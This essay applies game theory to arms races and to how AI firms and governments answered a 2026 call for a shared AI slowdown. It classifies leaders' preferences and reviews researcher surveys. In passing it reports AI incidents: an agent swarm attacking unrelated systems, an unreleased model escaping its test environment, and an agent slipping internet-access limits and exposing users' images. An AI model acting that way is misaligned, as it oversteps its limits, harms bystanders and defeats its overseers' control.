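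Records can also show disagreement within a single actor. In December 1954, a working group listed the State and Defense Departments' disagreements about arms control. A historian who found only one department's papers might have misjudged which game the country as a whole was playing. A similar mistake could happen with an AI company whose safety staff and sales staff want different things. Lawsuits may make a company's emails public sooner than archives release a government's papers, but people who expect a lawsuit write more carefully.

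### Did both superpowers want to disarm?

A researcher can ask decision-makers how they rank the outcomes instead of waiting for the archives. The psychologist Scott Plous did this in the 1980s, when most game theorists treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed the United States Senate and people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both countries' public declarations.

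Plous concluded that the arms race might be better described as a "perceptual dilemma". Each side liked mutual disarmament best, but believed the other most wanted to be the only one with nuclear weapons. The two sides therefore had different and mistaken views of the payoffs.

The stag hunt payoffs from the discussion of information (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) show how such a race could continue. Each country would disarm if it were more than two-thirds sure that the other would too. But each thinks the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences and will arm whatever happens. Each therefore expects to get 2 by arming and 0 by disarming, and both arm. Each then sees the other's new missiles as proof that its rival wanted to arm all along, although both would get 4 if they disarmed together.

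Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had already argued that countries which would all welcome a freeze can end up worse off because no higher authority holds them to one. In a perceptual dilemma, mistaken beliefs cause the harm even when no one is tempted to cheat. Plous's leaders were assurance-type actors, so good information about the other side could have ended the race. In Deadlock, the same information would not end it, because the actors prefer racing even if their rivals hold back.

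Plous (1987), in a follow-up article also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested what one side could do about such misunderstandings. The experiment compared a strategy of matching the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation and matched only afterwards. A cooperative opening might reassure a rival that also prefers mutual restraint, but it gives a Deadlock-type rival no reason to stop. One side could therefore test its rival by holding back a little for a short time and seeing whether the rival responds. With the standard payoffs, each round of restraint against a Deadlock-type rival would lower a dilemma-type player's payoff by 1, the difference between P and S, so the step should be small. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, such an experiment can show which strategies work in a given game, but not which game the superpowers were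 playing.

### How far to trust the answers

Plous's finding is weaker for the Soviet side, because the people standing in for Soviet leaders could say only what they thought those leaders wanted. Both governments also had reasons to praise disarmament in public.

The American answers are especially valuable because they came from people with real power, but that power also gave them a reason to be careful about what they said. A senator who privately wanted nuclear superiority would lose nothing by saying that mutual disarmament would be best, and could justify more weapons by adding that the Soviets would never agree. Plous found exactly this combination of answers, so it is hard to tell from the survey whether a senator wanted to race or was afraid to stop.

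Rankings of outcomes also leave out the risk of cheating. A person who rates "both sides disarm" is rating a world in which both have really disarmed. A senator who expected the Soviets to cheat could sincerely rank mutual disarmament first and still vote against every treaty a president was likely to negotiate. That senator would not have Deadlock preferences, but a diplomat could not rely on the survey to predict the senator's vote.

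Averages can also be misleading. The Senate approves a treaty only by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. If 60 senators preferred disarmament and 40 preferred the race, a survey could show that the Senate favoured disarmament on average, but a disarmament treaty would still fail.

### Races that somebody wanted

Downs and colleagues traced different arms races to different orders of preference, and held that in some races a side really did prefer arming to mutual limits. They asked how well one-sided restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation would work in each case. They drew their examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war, including Britain against France from 1840 to 1866 and Argentina against Chile from 1890 to 1902.

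They also named four kinds of uncertainty that make an opponent's preferences hard to judge. A government may misrepresent what it wants, its rival may have poor intelligence, the rival may misinterpret good intelligence, or the government may not fully control its own armed forces. Some combinations of preferences can produce an arms race only when the countries are poorly informed. So misunderstanding can cause an arms race, as Plous thought, but arms races can also happen without it.

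Evangelista's documents on the 1955 talks show that actors sometimes do want to race. They do not refute Plous, who surveyed different people about thirty years later, but they are a reason to be cautious about surveys. American officials surveyed in 1955 might well have said that they preferred disarmament and doubted the Soviets, because that was the respectable thing to say.

The studies support considering both explanations for any particular race. Oye's advice to think of Deadlock first is useful here mainly because an actor in Deadlock has a motive to look like one in a perceptual dilemma, while few actors have a motive to do the reverse.

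### Afraid of the inspectors

Coe and Vaynman assume, contrary to Deadlock, that both rivals would be better off limiting their arms. Weapons are expensive, and the rivals could in principle agree to the same division of power without paying for them. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that would help the inspecting side win a war.

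In their model, one country might secretly arm and the other watches it. The first country keeps to an agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]g ≥ δλw − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance of detecting it if it does not succeed. The agreement's value to the two countries together is g, which is the most the watching country could offer to reward compliance. The cheat's gain from arming successfully rather than being punished is w, the cost of an attempt is k, and the weight on the next period is δ. The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

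Suppose g = 20, w = 60, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching country must detect at least 19% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, it must detect at least 47%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A security requirement also caps inspection, because beyond some point the watching country would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. If the country under inspection could safely allow only enough access for a 40% detection rate, an agreement would be possible when the chance of success is 10% but not when it is 20%, even though both countries would want limits on arming in either case.

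Iraq's dispute with the United States is their most striking example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid them. The same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American intelligence officers had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which the Americans later captured, include discussions of whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

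Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The officials were wrong to assume that a refusal could have only one cause. But Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so it wasn't an innocent party that simply wanted a deal.

### Changing the inspection to find the motive

Some of Coe and Vaynman's other cases come closer to an experiment, because the same governments considered deals that needed different amounts of inspection. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so governments could check on each other through spies and newspapers. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Britain resisted inspections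 partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

A government that rejected all limits on weapons would not have signed the naval treaties. Britain may still have valued bombers more than battleships, but its cabinet cited fear of exposure as a reason in its papers, so Coe and Vaynman's explanation is fairly convincing in this case.

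The US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles gives a cleaner comparison. Talks from 1980 to 1983 failed. In the next round, starting in 1985, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two countries signed in 1987. If the Soviets had preferred the race itself, better sensors should have made no difference.

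However, Soviet politics changed at the same time. The political leadership decided that its generals had opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, so the country's objections may have weakened partly for domestic reasons. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. One government's refusal may therefore be weak evidence of what the next will do.

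The same method could work for AI. Someone who suspects that a company fears exposure could keep the proposed slowdown the same and change only the inspection. Data centres hold trained models, research methods and customers' data together, so ordinary inspectors might see far more than they need. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a country has complied, although both sides would have to trust it. If a company accepts the slowdown once it is offered such a monitor, its earlier objection was probably sincere. If it raises a new objection each time someone resolves the last one, Deadlock becomes the more likely explanation.

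The theory assumes that g, the amount the two sides save by agreeing, is positive. If g is zero or negative, as it is for two Deadlock players, better detection cannot make the agreement worthwhile. The assumption is reasonable for weapons, which mostly cost money, but less so for AI, which also earns money and may cure diseases. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology. A country could therefore refuse limits on AI because of what it would give up at home, even if inspections did it no harm and its rivals were honest.

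### What to ask the people who run AI companies

A survey that asks only how fast AI should develop cannot distinguish the two types of actor. Someone who answers "more slowly" may mean that everyone should slow down, or only that competitors should. Public statements by AI leaders are ambiguous in the same way. A survey comparable to Plous's would ask leaders to rank all four outcomes separately for a permanent halt, a pause with an end date and a slower pace.

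It would also need to vary the conditions that Plous's ranking left out. The answers to three versions of the same slowdown would help to separate the motives:

| Everyone complies, no inspectors needed | One rival in five cheats | Everyone complies, intrusive inspectors | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Wants the slowdown |
| Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Fears cheating |
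| Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Fears exposure or the enforcer |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Deadlock-type about this slowdown |

Leaders should also guess how their rivals would answer. If most leaders accepted the first version but expected their rivals to refuse it, AI competition would look like Plous's perceptual dilemma, and publishing the results could help. If most refused, publication would not help, but follow-up questions about the risk of disaster and the downsides of delay might show which beliefs the refusals depended on. The sample should include board members, major investors and government officials, since the head of a company may want to slow down but be unable to.

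Getting sincere answers would still be a problem, and anonymity is hard to promise when only a handful of companies matter. One technique is to have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal what that person thinks. If 65% say "yes" to the statement "I would refuse even a perfectly enforced slowdown", about 30% of the group hold that view. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, and with 25 it is about 37, which is too wide to be much use for the small number of people at the top.

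Sealed commitments might work better. Each leader would sign or decline to sign a binding commitment to slow down, then give it to a trusted third party, who would announce only whether everyone had signed. The commitments would take effect only if everyone had. A dilemma-type developer would risk very little by signing, because it would never have to hold back alone. A Deadlock-type developer would get no publicity from signing insincerely, and might be bound by its signature. If the attempt failed, outsiders would learn that at least one leader had declined, but not who or why.

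## Which companies and governments turned down a shared slowdown in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft publicly welcomed the idea, the heads of Meta and Nvidia saw no need for it, and President Trump dismissed it. Restraint here means the slower pace that Amodei proposed. A complete halt is discussed separately because some of the people who welcomed a slower pace would refuse to stop entirely.

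### What Amodei put on the table

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

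His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

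A company could accept any of these and refuse the others. The evaluators alone would not slow anyone down. An agreement among companies in democracies would bind a developer's American rivals but leave Chinese developers free. Only the third step could bind everyone, and Amodei acknowledged that it might be only partly possible.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If that lead were nine months, a six-month slowdown would leave American companies three months ahead, and a one-year slowdown would leave them three months behind. The slowdown of a "year or two" that Amodei hoped for might therefore need China's agreement.

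### Four who said yes

An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", with no conditions. Musk heads SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, he had suggested in an interview that summer that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, because officials would struggle to judge them.

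Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, having already told his staff that he was open to a voluntary pause if rival companies joined in (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had also said that it would work with other leading developers with or without government support. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. He also said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In the same week, he called for an agreement between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*).

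That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of evaluators inside companies, as long as a handful of companies did not control the process. He wanted other countries and academics to have a say.

Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet shown that they meant the same thing by "slow". Altman went furthest of the four, because he accepted that slowing down would require sacrifices and asked for an agreement with China. The other three endorsed an aim that a Deadlock-type actor could also have endorsed for publicity.

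On Saturday night David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a poor test of their motives, because companies that want a shared slowdown would also refuse to hold back while Meta, Google and Chinese developers could keep racing.

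### Two who saw no need

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied on 15 September that companies already have a strong reason to make their models safe, because people will not use AI agents that fail to do what they ask. He added that companies face large legal claims if their models cause harm, and argued that each should move at whatever pace lets it train safely. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his example that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait.

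Customers can punish a company for faults they notice and suffer from. They have much less influence over a model that a company uses only internally to build its next one, where Amodei saw much of the danger. They also could not switch to a competitor after a disaster large enough to harm everyone. Zuckerberg's argument is sound for ordinary product safety, but his conclusion about a shared slowdown follows only if the other risks are small.

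Zuckerberg also said that Meta uses a significant majority of its computing power to serve people and is not racing to build self-improving AI. If so, a limit on self-improving AI would slow Meta less than its rivals, and one might expect a company that wanted to win to support it. But a slowdown could also lock in the companies' current ranking, and Meta was not in the lead. A dilemma-type company in Meta's position might refuse a slowdown that kept it behind but accept one that let it catch up.

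Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that most leading AI companies use. He had objected to a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. At a conference on 15 September, he said that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" and said that no new laws were necessary. At the same event, Amodei argued that customers were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value of existing AI, so they could keep benefiting even if progress stopped.

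Huang's customers buy more chips when they race, because a dozen builders need more chips than one. This gives Nvidia the same payoffs as a believer in racing. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a rule about what models can do would not. Huang would therefore probably still want a race if China dropped out, though Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't prove him wrong about safety.

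On 3 December, Jensen Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a reason that does involve rivals. He said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America "must win the global AI competition" for its security and prosperity. He also wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, with the most advanced chips going to America first. A government that took this advice would be competing with China, while Nvidia itself would sell to nearly everyone.

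### Washington and Beijing

When reporters asked President Trump about the proposal on 13 September, he said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

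Trump's remark about China could have two motives. He may fear that China would catch up during an American slowdown, in which case he might accept one that bound both countries. Or he may expect to win, in which case he may prefer racing even to a perfectly enforced joint slowdown, like the leader with an 80% chance of winning in the earlier model. His refusal fits both motives, because nobody had offered him a slowdown that bound China. His remark about things that won't happen points more clearly towards Deadlock, because someone who puts the risk at about zero has nothing to gain from any slowdown.

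But his government accepts some limits on AI companies. In June it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

China's foreign ministry called the talk of a slowdown fearmongering. China had reason to dislike this offer whatever it thought of the danger, though the remark sounds like a low estimate of the risk. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would slow down by no more than their lead, and the United States would seek China's cooperation while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic had argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official could read the plan as a promise that China would stay second. A country that was behind but preferred mutual restraint to a race would refuse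 those terms, and might still accept a slowdown that treated both countries alike.

### From the accord to the second essays

On 29 September the White House and the leading companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. So Zuckerberg and Huang reject a shared limit on speed but accept some outside checking. That makes fear of inspection a less likely reason for their refusal to slow down, although auditors hired by a company may see less than evaluators with an employee's access.

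The US and Chinese governments moved a little closer in the same period. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when Trump met President Xi in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account included keeping AI "always under human control". Neither statement covers how fast AI should develop. A government that prefers racing even if its rivals hold back could sincerely want both a hotline and human control.

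Amodei published his second essay, with its principles for legislation, on 30 November. Several of its proposals were more specific than those of September:

- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine leading models.
- The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
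- An agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with the limits rising as confidence in safety measures grows. They also said shared standards should keep careful companies from losing out to less careful ones, which is the worry of a dilemma-type or assurance-type actor.

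Parekh observes that OpenAI named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Such a proposal would be enough if every company were assurance-type and could see that the others were holding back. Dilemma-type companies would cheat, and outsiders might not notice. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to set the limits. According to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its private code, so nobody outside the company could check them.

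### What the companies did

A pause that sets a company back is better evidence of its willingness to slow down than an essay. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and said that this had set it back against competitors. The September pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

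A company may pause after an incident for more than one reason. Huang also thinks a company should stop when it finds something is unsafe, and Zuckerberg says Meta did so with Muse. If the delay to Muse doesn't show that Meta is an assurance-type company, OpenAI's pauses alone don't show that OpenAI is one. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, so a pause in training may have freed chips it needed for customers.

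Anthropic announced two steps of its own with the second essay. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main aims were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research on improving later ones.

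Both steps are small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the effects on earlier milestones:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 to 4 months |
| Amodei's hope for a slowdown | 1 to 2 years |

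The waits achieve so little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates all come from versions of one model of AI progress, built by Lifland's organisation, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. But even if the true delays were twice as long, Anthropic's own steps would give the world much less than the year Amodei wanted.

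A Deadlock-type company might accept a delay of a few weeks in return for good publicity. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), so investors evidently did not expect the steps to do the company much harm. Still, no incident had forced Anthropic to act and no rival had yet promised to match it, so this is slightly better evidence than OpenAI's pauses.

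In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web (2026) noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. It would probably rather race alongside its rivals than pause for long while they race (P > S), which is a reason to doubt its promises to stop alone. The change is little evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a shared agreement, because deadlock-type, dilemma-type and assurance-type actors all have that preference.

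What AI executives fund and lobby for offers some further evidence of whether they would accept rules that bind everyone. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay, had also backed Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI laws. He may sincerely want common standards but distrust the government to set them, which would explain why the essay names no enforcer. Leaving out an enforcer would also suit someone who wanted credit for caution without a law. Amodei, by contrast, publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that any federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. Those positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and lawsuits.

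Musk's conduct is harder to reconcile with his words. Three days after he endorsed the essay, Fortune reported that he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet. The expansion gives no sign that "Dario is right" committed xAI to anything, though new data centres can run safe models as well as dangerous ones, and even a developer that preferred a shared slowdown would keep building until an agreement bound its rivals.

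### Would Anthropic gain from a slowdown?

When Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Karpf notes that it had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was talking about a possible $30 trillion market. A company in that position might prefer a freeze to an even race, whatever it thought about safety. Amodei also told other companies that a coordinated slowdown need not mean giving up "commercial advantage", which could reassure the leader more than anyone else.

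The details of the second essay count somewhat against this suspicion. In September Amodei had considered limiting the pace either by capping the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities or by blocking models that cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the threshold, which would stop the most capable model first. While the leader waits for approval, a company six months behind can keep training until it reaches the same point, so the rule could shrink Anthropic's lead.

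The effect might reverse if Anthropic could get approval faster than its rivals. It has more experience than most at writing the kind of safety assessments an agency would demand, and it would have helped design the test. A fixed waiting period for everyone would be harder to exploit this way.

### One standard for nine actors

Each actor can be classified by whether its reason for refusing would disappear if an agreement bound every rival and inspectors could check compliance. A fear that China would catch up would disappear, which suggests a dilemma-type or assurance-type actor. If an actor refuses because it believes speed and safety do not conflict, it would still have that reason under the agreement, which suggests Deadlock. An actor may hold that belief because it loves speed or because it thinks the risk is low, and better evidence could change only its estimate of the risk.

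Distinguishing dilemma-type actors from assurance-type ones requires further evidence, such as a willingness to hold back when they could have raced ahead. The table lists an actor's type as undetermined if the actor has offered only a few words of support. All the types describe preferences about a slower pace.

| Actor | What was on offer | Answer | Main reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
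| Amodei (Anthropic) | Slower pace in democracies, then talks with China | Proposed it | Safety work needs time to keep up | Assurance, weakly, towards American rivals; dilemma towards China |
| Altman (OpenAI) | The same | Yes, with a US-China compact | Shared rules protect careful companies | Dilemma or assurance |
| Musk (SpaceX) | The same | Yes, no conditions given | Long-standing fear of AI | Undetermined |
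| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The same | Yes in principle | Right direction at a critical moment | Undetermined |
| Nadella (Microsoft) | The same | Yes, if a few companies do not control it | Humans must stay in control | Undetermined |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | The same | No | Customers and liability already make companies careful | Deadlock, perhaps from a low estimate of risk |
| Huang (Nvidia) | The same | No | Speed and safety do not conflict | Deadlock |
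| Trump (United States) | Support for American companies slowing down first | No, but guardrails possible | Lead over China; the dangers "won't happen" | Undetermined, leaning towards Deadlock |
| Chinese government | Coordination while export limits stay | Dismissed it | Fearmongering | Undetermined |

The two clearest refusals came from Meta and Nvidia, of which only Meta builds leading models. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's refusal is firmer because his stated reason and his company's sales both give him grounds to oppose a slowdown. Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg's could change if someone offered a slowdown that let Meta catch up, or if he came to see the risks as larger.

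Amodei's entry is split because he wants different things from his American and Chinese rivals. He took small steps before his American competitors did, and he wants rules that would bind his own company. But he wants democracies to build powerful AI before China does, and he supports export controls that slow only China. Someone with those aims might well prefer to race if China alone held back, as a dilemma-type actor would.

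Altman's answer is the hardest to classify. He called for a compact with China, which is central to what a dilemma-type developer would want, but OpenAI's later proposal left out the enforcement such a compact would need to work. The case for putting OpenAI in one of the two cooperative types would be much stronger if the company supported a binding law with outside checks.

### When restraint means a halt

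Several entries change if the question is whether everyone should stop. Amodei's second essay calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". Someone who wants a halt could also forecast that it is infeasible, but calling it undesirable expresses a preference against it. Two of the reasons he gives for that preference, the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely, would still favour building if every government agreed to halt.

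Amodei therefore has Deadlock preferences about a halt but not about a slower pace. For example, if he values an all-out race at 2, a shared slower pace at 3 and a shared halt at 0, he would sign a treaty to slow down but refuse one to stop. He adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that nobody could build AI safely.

| Actor | Slower pace | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Assurance or dilemma | Deadlock, unless safe AI proves impossible |
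| Altman | Dilemma or assurance | Probably Deadlock |
| Musk, Hassabis, Nadella | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Zuckerberg, Huang | Deadlock | Almost certainly Deadlock |
| Trump | Undetermined, leaning towards Deadlock | Probably Deadlock |
| Chinese government | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and they list scientific discovery, new businesses and treatments for disease among its benefits. These benefits are reasons to build with or without rivals. They also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so OpenAI may see some value in several companies building at once.

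OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes control of the future away from humanity, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Almost anyone except a successionist would agree. The developer in the earlier model has the same preference and still wants to race when the risk is below 3.2%. OpenAI's statement would be more informative if it gave the level of risk at which the company would stop.

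Some critics think a slower pace would make too little difference. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. If he is right, the slower pace that companies agreed to in September leaves most of the danger in place.

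Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so a deal between the two countries is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States first pause AI research and development to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume work, but go as slowly as they could without losing. An assurance-type country would behave this way, holding back while it still hoped its rival would too. The United States would learn more about China's preferences from this plan than from any statement by China's foreign ministry so far, but it would use up part of the lead that Trump wants to keep.

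## What do AI researchers, company staff and the public want?

Most people who build AI, and nearly everyone who will live with it, have no say in whether a company or government accepts a slowdown. Surveys partly show what they want, but pollsters usually ask only whether AI is moving too fast. To identify people with Deadlock preferences, a survey has to include the option of everyone holding back, which here means slowing down, not stopping.

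### What "too fast" and "too slow" leave out

People with quite different preferences can give a pollster the same answer:

| Main concern | Likely answer about the pace | A slowdown by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cures as soon as possible | Too slow | Refuses |
| Fears that China is catching up | Too slow | Accepts |
| Likes the present pace | About right | Refuses |
| Fears losing a job to AI | Too fast | Accepts |
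| Fears AI, but fears the enforcer more | Too fast | Refuses |

Someone who wants faster AI progress only because of China is a dilemma-type actor and would sign a treaty that also bound China. Deadlock-type actors may include people who think the current pace is about right, who are easy to overlook but would be slightly worse off under a joint slowdown.

That person might also want one side to race while the other held back, depending on what they care about. Suppose they care only about the world's overall pace of AI development, and that this pace is 10 when both developers race, 8 when only one does and 6 when neither does. If their ideal pace is 10 or more, every developer that slows down moves the world further from it, so they want each developer to race whatever the other does. That makes them believers. Someone whose ideal pace was 6 would want both to slow down.

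### Researchers, as of 2023

The most useful survey of researchers is three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. One question asked what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", so they were choosing a pace for every project at once.

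| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers | Share who wanted this rate or a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 38.4% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 65.3% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 95.2% |
| Much slower | 4.8% | 100% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (35%). The 65% who wanted the current speed or faster presumably prefer the current speed to a slower one, and so would rank the existing race above a joint slowdown.

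That figure needs some caution, because the question asked about humanity's prospects, which may not be what a researcher would act on. It also didn't say what the extra time from a slower pace would be for, and a slowdown that gave safety work time to catch up might have been more popular. Of those asked, 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress. Only 15% of the people invited took part, although Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect.

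The survey's date matters more, because AI progress has since sped up a great deal, and a researcher who wanted "somewhat faster" progress in 2023 may think today's pace is too fast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the survey in a peer-reviewed journal, but the answers date from 2023.

The researchers' estimates of the danger can be roughly compared with the earlier model, in which the developer prefers an even race to a permanent halt when the risk of disaster is below 3.2%. In the survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If all the researchers had that developer's values, at most 42% would have Deadlock preferences about a halt. Yet only 5% wanted "much slower" progress, and a halt is slower still. Evidently many researchers who saw a sizeable risk either valued AI's benefits more highly than that developer does or doubted that going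 slower would make AI safer.

More recent studies of experts have asked about danger and timing instead of the pace they want. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how it will affect society. We can't tell from either set of answers whether someone would accept a joint slowdown, since a person who expects AGI soon may be delighted or alarmed.

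A survey of both sides of the supposed race would be more useful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China, and predicts many contradictory answers but perhaps some unexpected agreement. The proposed questions are about which risks AI poses and how to deal with them, so the survey would still need a question about everyone holding back.

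### Company staff and the July letter

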